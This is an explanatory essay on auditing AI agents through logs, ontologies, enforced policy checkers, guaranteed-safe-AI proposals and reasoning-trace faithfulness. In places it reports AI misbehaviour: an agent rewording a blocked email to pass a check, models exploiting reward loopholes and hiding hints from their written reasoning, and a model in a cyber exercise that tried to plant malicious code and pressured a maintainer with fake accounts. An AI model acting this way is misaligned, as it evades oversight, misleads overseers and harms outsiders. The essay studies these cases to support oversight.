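# Auditing AI agents through explicit world models and enforced policies

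## What an audit of an AI agent has to establish

An AI agent is a computer system in which an AI model, usually a language model, carries out a task by taking actions such as searching databases, sending messages, editing files and paying invoices. Auditing an agent means working out afterwards, from records, what it did and whether the rules that applied to it allowed it. Auditors have long checked companies' statements against records in this way. Agents are harder to audit because the software that runs an agent often writes the only log of its actions, and because a neural network chooses each action in a way that nobody can read as a programmer reads code.

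*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple case in which a company's agent reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it on behalf of an employee. A day later, the recipient complains that the email revealed information that should have stayed private. The company has to find out what happened, whether the system followed policy, and who or what was responsible.

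A language model by itself only produces text. It cannot open a database or reach a mail server, so a surrounding program, called the harness, does that for it. The harness gives the model its instructions and a list of tools, which are functions such as "look up a customer" or "send an email". To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a structured request that names the tool and fills in its arguments, such as the recipient and body of an email. The harness runs the function and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The model then writes another tool call or a final answer. The email in this case took at least three tool calls: one for the customer records, one for the outside service and one for the sending.

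The harness usually writes a log as it runs. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a constructed example of a log entry for one outgoing email. The entry holds the agent's name and version, the user account behind the request, the name of the tool, the recipient, a fingerprint of the attached file, the time, and an identifier for matching the entry with other systems' records. It also records that someone using that account clicked a confirmation in the chat window. Many real logs hold less. Nian and colleagues say that in most deployed systems the company could not answer its three questions with confidence, because logs tend to leave out failed attempts, approvals and handoffs between agents.

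*Auditable Agents* also distinguishes accountability, auditability and auditing. Accountability is the aim, and a company has achieved it when an auditor can tell whether the agent followed policy and, if it did not, who or what was responsible. A system is auditable if it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence to make accountability possible. Auditing is the activity of reconstructing the agent's behaviour, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility. A company can hire an auditor after a complaint, but it can't make the system auditable then, because the evidence had to be produced while the agent ran. The paper's central thesis, that no agent system can be accountable without auditability, follows almost directly from these definitions, so the substantive question is how much and what kind of evidence is enough.

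Auditability also differs from observability and alignment. Observability tools, the dashboards engineers use to monitor running software, can show every prompt and tool name but still lack the approvals or the caller's identity. Alignment, the effort to make models behave as intended, lowers the chance of a bad email but does not establish what a particular system did on a given day. Some failures also start outside the model, such as when a tool changes or a person carelessly approves an action.

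### Five conditions for a verdict

Nian and colleagues derive their conditions from the form a defensible verdict would take, which they write as V = (s, c, ν, r, σ). The action under audit is s, its context is c, and ν is the finding ("comply" or "violate") under a stated policy. The responsible component or chain of components is r, and σ is the guarantee that protects the record from alteration. Each element needs its own kind of evidence, and the email case shows how any one kind can be missing.

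**Recoverable actions.** Suppose a log records every tool call, but only the tool's name and the time. The auditor can see that the agent queried the customer database and then sent an email, but not which customers it looked up, what the query returned or what the email contained. The auditor might still be able to check a rule that every email needs prior approval, but not a complaint about the email's content. Nian and colleagues therefore use two measures. The action coverage rate is the share of policy-relevant actions that left any trace. Record fidelity measures how much of each covered action was preserved, as the average share of the fields needed to reconstruct its effect. A log can score 1 on coverage and close to 0 on fidelity.

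An audit has to establish that the log covers the whole run. A log may have full entries for the database query and the email but omit that the agent first tried to send a different email, that a policy check blocked it, that the agent reworded the message and tried again, and that a person approved the second version. Without that history, the auditor cannot tell whether the agent worked around a block. Nian and colleagues count both the phases that the log covers and how much of the run falls into the gaps, because a log that covers nine phases out of ten may lack a single step or a thousand. A phase that nobody recorded still looks the same as one that never took place, unless the system marks where each phase begins and ends.

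**Checkable policy.** Suppose a company has a rule that nothing may leave the firm after the agent has opened a certain class of data, unless someone has sanitised the data first. The log holds the query, the result, the retry and the email in full, but it has no fields for the class of the data or whether it was sanitised. The case is then undecidable, because the auditor cannot tell whether the agent complied. Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a field that no relevant entry contains, no number of other entries will decide it. Whoever designs the log therefore needs to know the rules before the first run.

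**Attributable responsibility.** The agent that sent the email may have been working for another agent. Suppose agent A delegated the task to agent B, B chose a third-party skill (a packaged add-on that extends what an agent can do), and the skill called an outside service that returned the sensitive data. If the log shows only B's call, the auditor can establish that the email broke the rule, but not where the task came from or who chose the skill. The full chain runs from the user through agent, skill and tool to the service, sometimes with a human approval in between. When several components jointly produce an outcome, the chain becomes a network. Responsibility here means which component did what. Zhao and colleagues treat legal responsibility as a separate judgement that no such record settles.

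**Trustworthy evidence.** Finally, even a complete log needs protection against tampering. If it sits in an ordinary database table, anyone with write access could have changed it between the email and the complaint, and the company that keeps the table is a party to the dispute. Nian and colleagues grade protection in four steps: none, a log that only accepts additions, a log whose entries are linked by cryptographic fingerprints so that changing one breaks the links after it, and a log with digital signatures that an outsider can verify. Signing an old log makes later changes detectable, but not changes made before the signing.

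The five conditions depend on one another. Untrustworthy evidence undermines all the others, and nobody can check a policy against actions that left no record. It is less certain that five is the right number. Nian and colleagues argue that other candidates either reduce to these five (a timely finding falls under checkable policy) or, like privacy, limit how a company may collect evidence but aren't part of auditability. They acknowledge that they have no formal proof that the list is complete. Their definition of an auditable run also depends on minimum scores that each deployment has to set for itself, and they give no guidance on how high to set them.

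### Why the agent acted, and whether the act was allowed

The verdict V does not include the agent's reasons. This omission is defensible because the two questions people ask after an incident need different evidence.

An auditor can determine whether the email was allowed by comparing it with the rule, without examining the model's internals. The auditor needs the version of the rule in force that day, the email's recipient and content, and any approvals the rule requires.

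Establishing why the agent put a customer's details into the email is a separate task. The employee's instruction may have been ambiguous, the model may have mistaken the recipient for the customer, or a document it retrieved may have contained planted instructions. To choose between these explanations, an investigator wants the instructions, the retrieved data and any reasoning the model wrote down. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to log all of these, including how the agent broke up its goal, which plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. *Liquid Interfaces* (2026), a proposal for how autonomous systems might negotiate with one another, has the systems state their intentions and terms as explicit messages, and claims that an investigator can then reconstruct why they reached a given outcome. That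 claim is too strong when applied to a single agent's reasons, because a log can record the agent's stated intentions perfectly even if they don't reflect what produced the action.

Whether an act was permitted and why the agent did it are also separate questions. An agent can send a permissible email because a planted instruction told it to, and it can break a confidentiality rule through an innocent misreading. The reason does not change the verdict on the act, but a company that knows only that an email broke the rule does not yet know whether to repair the instructions, the tool or the model.

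The same limit applies to the people involved. When a log shows a click on "confirm" under an employee's account, Zhao and colleagues conclude only that the interface logged a confirmation. An auditor can't determine what the employee understood or intended, even from complete records.

*Agentic Service-Oriented Computing* (2026), a research manifesto, proposes a goal that falls between the two questions. It calls for a provenance graph, a linked record of a run's goals, planning steps, data sources, tool calls, policies and approvals, so that a responsible party can trace an action back to the person who delegated it without having to interpret the whole model. In the email case, the graph could show that a particular customer record was in the model's input when it drafted the text. This would narrow the possible explanations but not establish which one is correct. The manifesto lists building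 and querying these graphs among the field's research challenges.

### Explicit world models and enforced policies

In one proposal for meeting these demands, people write down the agent's model of the world in a form that both humans and programs can read, and a component outside the agent checks every action against explicit rules at a point the agent cannot bypass.

In an ordinary agent the picture of the world is scattered. Who the customers are, which address belongs to whom and what counts as confidential lie partly in the model's parameters and partly in the running text of the conversation, where no program can reliably look them up. Mantsivoda and Gavrilina (2026), in *Semantic Modeling for World-Centered Architectures*, propose a single shared description instead. They define a world as W = (E, R, S, A, T, C):

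- E is the set of entities. In the email case these would be customers, employees, records, addresses and messages.
- R is the set of relations among them, such as "this address belongs to that customer".
- S is the set of states the world can be in, and A the set of admissible actions, such as reading a record or sending a message.
- T: S × A → S gives the state that follows when an agent takes an action in a given state. Sending turns a draft into a sent message.
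- C is the set of constraints on states and transitions, for example that a message containing a customer's data may go only to that customer.

In their design, the state changes only through tools that the description of the world declares. The other half of the proposal is a reference monitor, the computer security term for a component that allows or blocks each action before it takes effect. If one had stood between the agent and the mail server, it could have looked up the recipient's address, found that it belonged to somebody else, and refused to send the email. The monitor needs the description to do this, because a tool call contains an address and some text but not whose address it is. If the agent can reach the mail server by another route, the description serves only as documentation, because the monitor can't block what the agent sends that way.

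*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) gives an example. A human expert describes the domain, a language model derives from that description the roles that agents and people can fill, and the system records every decision in an append-only ledger. Sterling proves that runs of the system are correct on suitable domains and presents two such domains, healthcare billing compliance and security vulnerability disclosure.

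Mantsivoda and Gavrilina restrict their approach to "suitable" worlds, where people can list what exists, the concepts change slowly and explicit rules govern action. Enterprises, financial systems and healthcare organisations qualify, but driving on open roads and creative work do not. The email case meets these conditions only in part, because the customer database is orderly but the body of an email can contain anything.

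The proposal also addresses one of the two questions more directly than the other. A checkpoint that blocks an email can report the exact rule and fact that triggered the block. This explains the checkpoint's decision, but not why the model generated the request to send the email.

### Ontologies, knowledge graphs, policies and the Model Context Protocol

In computing, an ontology is a formal vocabulary for a domain. It lists the kinds of things in the domain, the possible relations between them and the constraints that hold among them. For the company in the email case, it might define "customer", "record" and "message", and state that every record about a private customer is confidential and that only a person can approve a message. A program can draw conclusions from these general statements.

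A knowledge graph holds the particular facts. Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge Graphs*, note that the definition is contested and broadly define it as a graph of data meant to convey knowledge of the real world, in which nodes stand for entities and links for relations between them. "Santiago is the capital of Chile" is one link. "All capitals are cities" is a general statement, and expressing it requires more than links, such as an ontology or a rule. A program can combine the two statements to derive that Santiago is a city. It can likewise combine a link from a record to a private customer with the company's ontology to derive that the record is confidential, even though nobody marked it so. Knowledge graphs are easy to extend and tolerate gaps, since anyone who lacks a fact can leave out the link. For an auditor, a missing link may therefore mean only that nobody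 entered the fact.

A policy is a rule about which actions are allowed and when. For example, Zhao and colleagues use a policy that an email with an attachment may go outside the firm only under a permission that names the recipient and the file's fingerprint, and that a signed-in person approved before the email was sent. This is a structural policy, because a program can check it by comparing recorded fields. "Do not disclose information that could identify the customer" is a semantic policy, because checking it requires judging what a text means. Nian and colleagues limit their framework to structural policies and leave semantic ones as an open problem. However, the recipient in the email case was complaining about a disclosure, and an agent could follow every structural rule the company has and still send that email.

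The Model Context Protocol is a common format for connecting AI applications to tools and data. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published it in November 2024, and Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presents it as a replacement for the custom connection that every new data source had required. By July 2026, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement, developers were downloading its main software kits almost half a billion times a month. The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* describes three participants. The host is the AI application, and so does much of the harness's work. A server is a program that offers tools or data, and the host creates one client for each server to handle the connection. The client asks the server for its list of tools, and gets back each tool's name, a description and the arguments it expects.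 When the model chooses one, the client sends a call. For the email it might look like this, with some required metadata left out:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 3,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "send_email",
    "arguments": {
      "to": "j.ortiz@example.net",
      "subject": "Your enquiry",
      "body": "..."
    }
  }
}
```

The uniform format helps an auditor because the tool and its arguments always appear in the same places. The July 2026 version also copies the tool's name into the header of requests sent over the web, so a gateway between client and server can refuse a request after reading only the header.

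The protocol does not dictate how an application uses the model, and it leaves most of what an audit needs to whoever builds the application. The Model Context Protocol specification for tools recommends that a person be able to deny any call and that clients log tool use for audit purposes, but it does not require either. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes the host responsible for security policies and consent. The host also keeps the full conversation, and each server receives only the context it needs. In the email case, whoever runs the mail server could therefore keep an independent record of the request to send, including the recipient and text, but only the company would have the conversation that led to the request.

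## Writing down the agent's world as an ontology with rules

A written description of the world limits an agent only if the agent has to act through it. A model that only has an ontology in its instructions can misread or ignore it. Two systems from 2026 require agents to act through an ontology. In one, software turns the ontology into the only tools the agent can use to write data. In the other, agents can only propose changes, and a single component checks each change against rules drawn from the ontology before making it. Both systems keep a record in the ontology's vocabulary, so an auditor can look up a temperature or a refused payment as a named item instead of searching a transcript.

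### Compiling an ontology into tools

*Ontology-to-tools compilation for executable semantic constraint enforcement in LLM agents* (Zhou, Butler and colleagues, 2026) tests the tool-based design on chemistry articles. Its agent reads how to make metal–organic polyhedra, which are cage-like molecules of metal nodes and organic linkers. It enters the recipes into The World Avatar, a large knowledge graph whose ontologies already cover chemical species, synthesis steps and units of measurement. Data entry is less risky than sending emails or payments, but the agent still changes shared records through tool calls, and a wrong entry misleads whoever uses them later.

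The system works in two stages. In the preparation stage, a language model reads the ontology and some general instructions that mention no chemistry, then writes a Python program with functions for creating each kind of thing and adding each kind of relation. Another agent wraps those functions as Model Context Protocol tools. The generated program distinguishes hard constraints from soft ones. Hard constraints come from the ontology's formal statements, such as which kinds of things a relation may connect or what type of value a field takes, and the tools check them at every call. Soft constraints come from the ontology writers' plain-language comments, for example on what counts as a separate synthesis step. They go into the model's instructions as guidance and do not bind the agent. This division closely resembles the one between structural and semantic policies.

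In the second stage, the agent reads an article and fills the graph. One article has the phrase "heated at 120 C for 12 h". The ontology allows temperatures only in units from a fixed list. The preparation stage has therefore produced a tool that takes a reaction step, a number and a unit, and checks the unit against the list before writing anything. The agent calls the tool with step 3, the value 120 and the unit "C", copied from the article. The tool writes nothing and returns an error that names the faulty field and lists the permitted values, "degree Celsius" and "kelvin". The agent matches "C" to "degree Celsius" and calls again. This time the tool creates the entry, gives it an identifier and marks it as validated.

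An auditor with both calls could see what the agent attempted, which constraint stopped it and what it then changed. The tool ensures that an entry has the right form, but somebody still has to compare the entry with the article. If the agent had entered 210 instead of 120, or kelvin instead of Celsius, the call would have passed unless the ontology also set limits on plausible temperatures.

Zhou and colleagues made that comparison for 30 articles, from which annotators had recorded 6,705 items by hand. The researchers ran fixed queries over the finished graph to rebuild the same records, and counted an item as correct only if its value matched exactly. A fact that the agent had found but linked to the wrong thing therefore counted as missing. In the results below, precision is the share of the system's items that were correct, recall is the share of the annotators' items that the system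 found, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. "Building units" are the metal nodes and linkers, which the system works out using crystal databases. "Characterisation" covers measurements on the product.

| Category | Annotated items | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesis steps | 4,940 | 0.831 | 0.855 | 0.843 |
| Characterisation | 926 | 0.868 | 0.722 | 0.788 |
| Reaction chemicals | 675 | 1.000 | 0.582 | 0.736 |
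| Building units | 164 | 0.762 | 0.780 | 0.771 |
| All items together | 6,705 | 0.844 | 0.808 | 0.826 |

Everything in the graph had passed the constraint checks, because the tools were the only way to add data, but 999 of the 6,414 items were still wrong. The system entered no wrong reaction chemicals but missed 282 of 675, probably because articles name the same substance in different ways. An auditor could therefore rely on the chemicals listed in such a graph but could not conclude anything from a chemical's absence.

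Disabling the constraint checks reduced F1 for synthesis steps from 0.843 to 0.572, mostly because recall dropped. The agent produced missing or inconsistent step numbers, split single steps into several and used placeholder values. F1 for the other three categories barely changed. Removing the external databases instead reduced F1 for building units from 0.771 to zero and for characterisation from 0.788 to 0.610, but for steps by only 0.043. Constraint checks therefore seem to help most where the ontology imposes a lot of structure, as with ordered steps, but they cannot supply facts. The experiment removed the checks and their error messages together, so it does not separate the benefit of rejecting a bad entry from the benefit of telling the agent why.

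The remaining errors in the steps are concentrated in a few fields, mainly step order, action descriptions and key parameters, and a minority of articles account for a large share of them. Model fees were $5.70 for generating the tools and prompts and $3.35 for each article. The agent ran on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, and a current model would probably score higher because later models have surpassed both. The study covers one ontology and one collection of articles, and it has not yet tested changing the ontology and regenerating the tools.

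In the email case, the same method could produce a tool for sending a customer's record. The tool would take the identifiers of a record and an address, and send the record only if the graph links both to the same customer. The agent could then no longer enter arbitrary addresses. But if the tool also accepted a covering message, the agent could still write a private detail into it, and checking field types would not detect this.

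### Agents that propose and a component that commits

Checking each call separately is not enough when several agents draw on the same resource. Sterling gives the example of two agents that share a budget of $100,000, where each sees only its own part of the system. Agent A could spend $45,000 and agent B could spend $60,000. Either payment fits within the budget, so each agent can find its own payment acceptable, but together they come to $105,000. Database researchers call this failure write skew, in which two operations are each valid on the data they read but together break a rule about the data as a whole.

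Sterling's architecture, Agentic Redux, takes away the agents' power to change anything. An agent receives the slice of the system's state that it needs for its work and returns a proposal. A component called the meta-agent, which sees the whole state, handles the proposals one at a time. Despite its name, the meta-agent does not need a language model, because its task is to run through a checklist:

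1. It computes the candidate state, the state that would result from the proposal.
2. It evaluates the rules on that candidate in a fixed order, stopping at the first one that fails.
3. If every rule passes, it installs the candidate as the new state. Otherwise it keeps the old state and, depending on the rule, either rejects the proposal or escalates it to a person.
4. In every case it adds one entry to a log.

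Suppose A's proposal arrives first, when nobody has spent anything.

| Log entry | Proposal | Total in the candidate state | Outcome | Failed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A spends $45,000 | $45,000 | Approved | None |
| 2 | B spends $60,000 | $105,000 | Rejected | Total spending may not exceed $100,000 |

The total stays at $45,000 after the second entry. If B's proposal had arrived first, B would have received its $60,000 and the meta-agent would have refused A. The system stays within budget either way, but who gets the money depends on whose proposal arrives first, not on which purchase matters more. A company that wants more important purchases funded first has to write a rule for that too.

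An invariant is a rule that must hold in every state, such as the spending limit. Sterling derives invariants from an ontology that follows Basic Formal Ontology, a general template that separates lasting things, such as a patient, from the processes that happen to them and the roles they hold. Each policy rule in the ontology yields at least one invariant, along with a list of the fields it refers to. Any precondition for a process then becomes an invariant as well. An invariant is local if one agent's slice contains all its fields. The budget rule is cross-cutting because it spans both agents' slices, so only a component with access to both can check it. A language model can draw up the whole list of invariants. To verify the list, a person follows the ontology's central entity, such as the patient, through its life cycle and checks at each transition that the invariants block everything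 the domain forbids.

One of the two worked domains shows why a wider view matters. Arizona's public health insurance programme limits how many definitive drug tests it pays for, based on how long the patient has been abstinent. Patients who have gone more than 90 days without a positive test are in a lenient tier and may have three in 90 days. A positive test moves them to a strict tier, which allows one every seven days. In Sterling's example, a patient in the lenient tier has a negative definitive test on 23 March. On 26 March a cheaper preliminary test detects opioids, and the clinic orders a definitive test to confirm the result. A billing agent with the old tier on file counts this as the second of three permitted tests. But the positive result has moved the patient into the strict tier, where the 23 March test has used up the week's allowance, so the insurer will not pay. The meta-agent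 can catch this because it has access to the lab orders, the claims and the clinical record together.

### What the two theorems guarantee

Sterling proves two main theorems about this architecture. The first is that if the initial state satisfies every invariant, so does every state the system can reach, whatever outside inputs it receives. These inputs include everything the program cannot determine for itself, such as the language models' responses, the tools' outputs, the clock readings and the order in which the meta-agent takes up simultaneous proposals. The theorem therefore covers agents that hallucinate, agents under an attacker's control and every possible timing.

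The proof is by induction on the steps of a run. The initial state satisfies the invariants by assumption. Only one operation can change the state, and it runs only after the exact state it will install has passed every invariant. So if the state satisfies the invariants before a step, it also satisfies them afterwards. The proof assumes nothing about the agents, so the result holds however they behave. It depends entirely on where the check is placed and which invariants are listed.

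The second theorem is that every decision by the meta-agent adds exactly one entry to the log, no other operation writes to the log, and no operation alters or removes an entry. Each entry holds an identifier, the time, the outcome and the proposed action. For a refusal or an escalation, it also holds the first invariant that failed and an explanatory message. Since the function that turns one state into the next is deterministic, an auditor who has that function, the initial state and the log can replay the approved actions and recover every state that followed. The log also includes refused attempts, which many ordinary logs lack. Entries have no field for an agent's reasons, but in some designs agents choose their actions by computing over the explicit model, which would leave a trace of their reasons too.

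Both theorems describe a formal system, and they apply to a real one only under several conditions. The software has to implement the design correctly. Sterling expects bugs and recommends a separate monitoring layer around each agent. The invariants have to express the policy that people intended, because the meta-agent will enforce a badly worded rule just as strictly. The recorded state also has to match the facts. If agent B has its own access to the bank, for example, the account can go over $100,000 while the ledger stays under it. In Sterling's other domain, the disclosure of security vulnerabilities, five of the nine invariants depend on outside events, such as the release of a patch, that the surrounding software must report accurately.

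In both domains, a human supervisor decides the escalated cases and has the authority to approve a change that breaks an invariant. The extended proofs apply only when the supervisor's decision preserves the invariants and all other activity stops while the supervisor decides. The theorems also do not guarantee that the system accomplishes anything, since a system that refused every proposal would satisfy both theorems.

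Sterling offers a proof with working code for domains chosen because they suit the design, but no field trial and no results from real insurance claims or disclosures. A language model wrote about 90% of the appendix of formal proofs over repeated rounds, during which Sterling caught errors in earlier versions. Engineers at the payment company Cash App independently built a nearly identical framework for financial compliance, which is one modest sign that the design meets a practical need.

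### Guaranteed safe AI and the gap between model and world

A checker can tell whether a payment exceeds a budget by doing arithmetic on recorded numbers. But many rules concern consequences, and to decide whether an action will injure someone, the checker needs a model that predicts what the action will do. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes building AI systems around such predictions. Its framework has three components besides the AI itself, which can remain a black box. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a certificate that the system, or a particular output, meets the specification relative to the world model.

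They want certificates because testing can only find failures, and it may miss some. OpenAI, for instance, had experts evaluate ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of release. A certificate can be a proof that covers all inputs, an upper bound on the probability of harm, or an estimate of that bound that improves with more computation.

Dalrymple and colleagues also grade how rigorous each component is. World models range from level 0 to level 5. At level 0, the assumptions stay implicit in the training data. Level 1 covers black-box simulators, and level 3 covers causal models that human experts have fully audited. At level 5, the specification holds in every possible world, so no model is necessary. Specifications range from level 0, which means no specification, to level 7, a complete account of everything humans might want. Level 2 includes natural-language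 rules that a black-box AI interprets. Level 3 covers hand-written formal rules for limited properties, which would include the $100,000 limit.

The basic objection, which Dickson (2024) makes in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, is that proofs apply to symbol systems with complete rules, and the world rarely reduces to such a system. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete symbolic rule sets. Even if they did, a system would need accurate data about the current situation before it could prove anything about what happens next. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds applies this objection to biology, where scientists do not know what much of human RNA does. He compares the knowledge required by some proposals to a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

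One answer from defenders is to include the uncertainty in the guarantee. Martinez Suñe, replying to Dickson, points out that a specification can refer to probabilities of harm, so the goal is to bound the risk rather than eliminate it. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that the system is safe for n steps relative to the model, then the system is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, this is about 90% for 100 steps and about 37% for 1,000. The bound remains valid over long tasks, but it soon becomes too weak to be much use unless the model is extremely reliable.

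Another answer is that a model can be correct without being exact. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) gives the example of a model that specifies only that a temperature will stay below 50. This can be true, and a proof can rely on it, even though the model does not predict the temperature. A model that allows for everything that might happen, and perhaps more, is called a sound overapproximation. Dalrymple and colleagues would model people this way, by giving the verifier a set of possible human behaviours and requiring safety under all of them.

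In the email case, a model that assumes the recipient could forward a message to anyone does not have to predict what the recipient will do. An email then counts as safe only if its contents would be harmless in anybody's hands, which is strict but workable. Personal advice is much harder to model this way, because people may react to it in so many ways that a model allowing for all of them would rule out almost all advice. In the comments on Ammann's post, one critic asks how anyone could construct a sound overapproximation of human psychology. Another, who attended the workshop where the framework's proponents drafted their paper, calls it "risible" to claim that useful overapproximations are feasible.

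Steve Omohundro, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, answers the biological objection in a comment on the same post. He suggests that a biosafety board could keep a list of permitted DNA sequences, and a gatekeeper in front of the DNA synthesis machine would check only whether a requested sequence is on the list. Nobody would have to prove which sequences are harmless. Experts would still have to deal with the hard biology, but they would do so before the AI acts.

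This is the most convincing reply for the agents that companies use now, because companies already work this way. An approval exists because an authorised person recorded it, and a budget is whatever the finance department has set. For such facts, the model and the world agree largely by convention. They can still differ when a record describes something outside the institution, such as an address that may have changed hands or a patch that someone wrongly marked as released.

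Dalrymple and colleagues add that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This helps with auditing because an investigator can compare a written assumption with what happened. It does not follow that anyone can write an adequate model of an open environment.

By 2026 related methods worked in narrow settings, but the framework was still a research programme for general-purpose agents. Ammann cites passenger aviation, railways and autonomous vehicles as areas with existing or near-term applications. When a critic called the programme vaporware, a supporter replied that the position paper was less than a year old and that the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency and others were funding projects that would test it. A year later, *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) still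 presents the central component as a vision. It proposes agents that learn a predictive model from experience while building a symbolic abstraction of it that a verifier can work with. It cites partial results as grounds for optimism, such as methods for learning world models with a measurable abstraction error.

Proofs have become easier to find. Omohundro expected AI to make theorem proving widely available, and Sterling's largely machine-written appendix is a small example of this. The main obstacle is now the other two components, the world model and the specification, which somebody still has to supply.

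### Who writes the ontology, and what it leaves out

The $5.70 that Zhou and colleagues spent on generating tools understates the cost of an explicit world model, because it covered only the translation of ontologies that earlier projects on The World Avatar had already built and curated. A company that starts without an ontology needs people who know the business well enough to say what exists in it and which rules apply. If its agents are to work with its partners' agents, the company also needs to agree on terms with those partners. The Spatial Web standards try to solve this problem with a shared ontology.

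Language models can do part of the work. Sterling, summarising studies from 2024 and 2025, reports that they created worse ontologies than human experts, but could do better than novice engineers. They did well in fields that people had already documented thoroughly. When researchers gave them well-structured gibberish, so that they could not rely on familiar material, they failed to work out how the concepts were related. On one benchmark, they were better than humans at reasoning over an existing ontology. Sterling divides the work between expert and model because of these findings. The studies predate the current models, so the gap with human experts may have narrowed.

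Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Effective and Reliable LLM Agents via Dynamic Ontology*, have language models write the entire ontology. In their system, OaK, a model reads a task description and sample data, then drafts a schema, which is a lightweight ontology of types, properties and relations. A logical reasoner checks the draft for contradictions. For example, it would reject a schema that requires a trip to last at least one day but also allows it to last zero days. A model then writes functions for searching and filtering the data, and the agent can access the data only through those functions. After the agent has tried some training tasks, a separate judge model reads the scores and the record of each attempt and suggests repairs. The loop runs for up to five rounds, after which the schema and the functions stay fixed.

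The reasoner and the judge model find different kinds of fault, as an early draft of a travel-planning schema shows. The draft described hotels by name, city, room type and price, but left out the minimum length of stay and the maximum number of guests, so the agent could book a cheap room that would not accept the party. The reasoner could not detect the omission, because a hotel without a minimum stay is not a contradiction. The judge model found it by examining the plans. Adding the two fields did not solve the problem until another repair made the search function use them.

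The results justify some confidence in this kind of drafting. On the travel benchmark, using DeepSeek-v4-flash, 15.3% of a standard agent's plans met every requirement, compared with 55.9% for OaK and 51.5% for the best competing method. On tasks about company policy in a simulated business-to-business sales organisation, the standard agent scored 47.5%, OaK 81.9% and the next best method 55.6%. Stopping after one round of construction made the travel plans substantially worse. OaK also took longer to run and generated more text than several of the competing methods.

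But the repairs depended on benchmarks that score every answer, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a reliable evaluator. Even after five rounds of this feedback, 44% of the travel plans still failed. A company writing an ontology for confidentiality has no such score, so it may learn that a field was missing only when a customer complains.

An ontology that omits a relevant property or rule of the world is more dangerous than one that omits a whole kind of thing. If a kind of thing is missing, the agent has no tool or term for it. It can do nothing, which is a visible failure, or force the case into the nearest existing category, which may not be visible. With a missing property or rule, the agent books the unsuitable hotel, or the meta-agent approves a payment that no invariant forbids, and the log records an action that passed every check. An auditor who tests the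 action against the same ontology will pass it too.

Escalation to a person helps only partly, because in Agentic Redux a proposal reaches the supervisor only when an invariant calls for it, and someone must have foreseen the case to write that invariant. Ammann proposes a check from outside the rules, in which software compares observations with the world model during operation and switches to a trusted backup system when they disagree. The critic who attended the drafting workshop thinks monitoring is an excellent idea but objects that it would be pointless if the guarantee were real. This objection is too strong, because the guarantee is relative to the model, and monitoring is a way to check whether the model still fits the world.

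Such gaps arise more often in some domains than in others. Mantsivoda and Gavrilina require bounded growth for their approach, meaning that new cases should fall within known concepts, as they mostly do in accounting and supply chains. For mixed settings such as smart factories, they suggest using the explicit model only for high-level coordination, above subsystems that rely on perception. But even an orderly business adds products, partners and legal duties, so its ontology has to change. The company needs to keep every old version and record when it applied. Otherwise a later auditor cannot tell whether an agent ignored a rule or acted before anyone had written it down.

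## Whether a reasoning trace shows why the agent acted

The log in Sterling's design records every proposal, approval and refusal, but not why an agent made a proposal. A reasoning trace is supposed to fill that gap, but people use the term for three different kinds of record. Most often it means the text a language model writes to work through a problem before it acts. It can also mean a translation into words of the numbers inside the model while it ran. For an agent that computes its actions from an explicit model of the world, the trace can be the computation itself, including the beliefs, preferences and arithmetic that led to the choice. A trace of any kind is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the action.

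### What models leave out of their written reasoning

To test whether written reasoning is faithful, researchers need cases where they already know what caused an answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic created such cases in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by giving models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint towards a particular answer. One hint was a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A, and another was a note that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint was very probably the cause, and the researchers corrected for switches that would have happened by chance. They then checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint.

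Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was on average longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a long and careful explanation is not evidence of a faithful one. Further training on answering correctly raised the rate of mentioning the hint at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder one.

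In another experiment, the researchers trained models in six environments, each with a loophole that let the models earn full marks without doing the task. The models learned to use the loophole on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six environments they mentioned it in fewer than 2% of their explanations.

These models are now old, and a model can easily use a multiple-choice hint without mentioning it, because following the hint requires no intermediate reasoning. An agent on a task of several hundred steps has to write down much more, if only to keep track of its plans. Written reasoning may therefore be more informative on long tasks than these percentages suggest.

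In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well models could break into a simulated network. It had left internet access on and switched some safety filters off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), its model Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems and only then examined what the agents had been doing.

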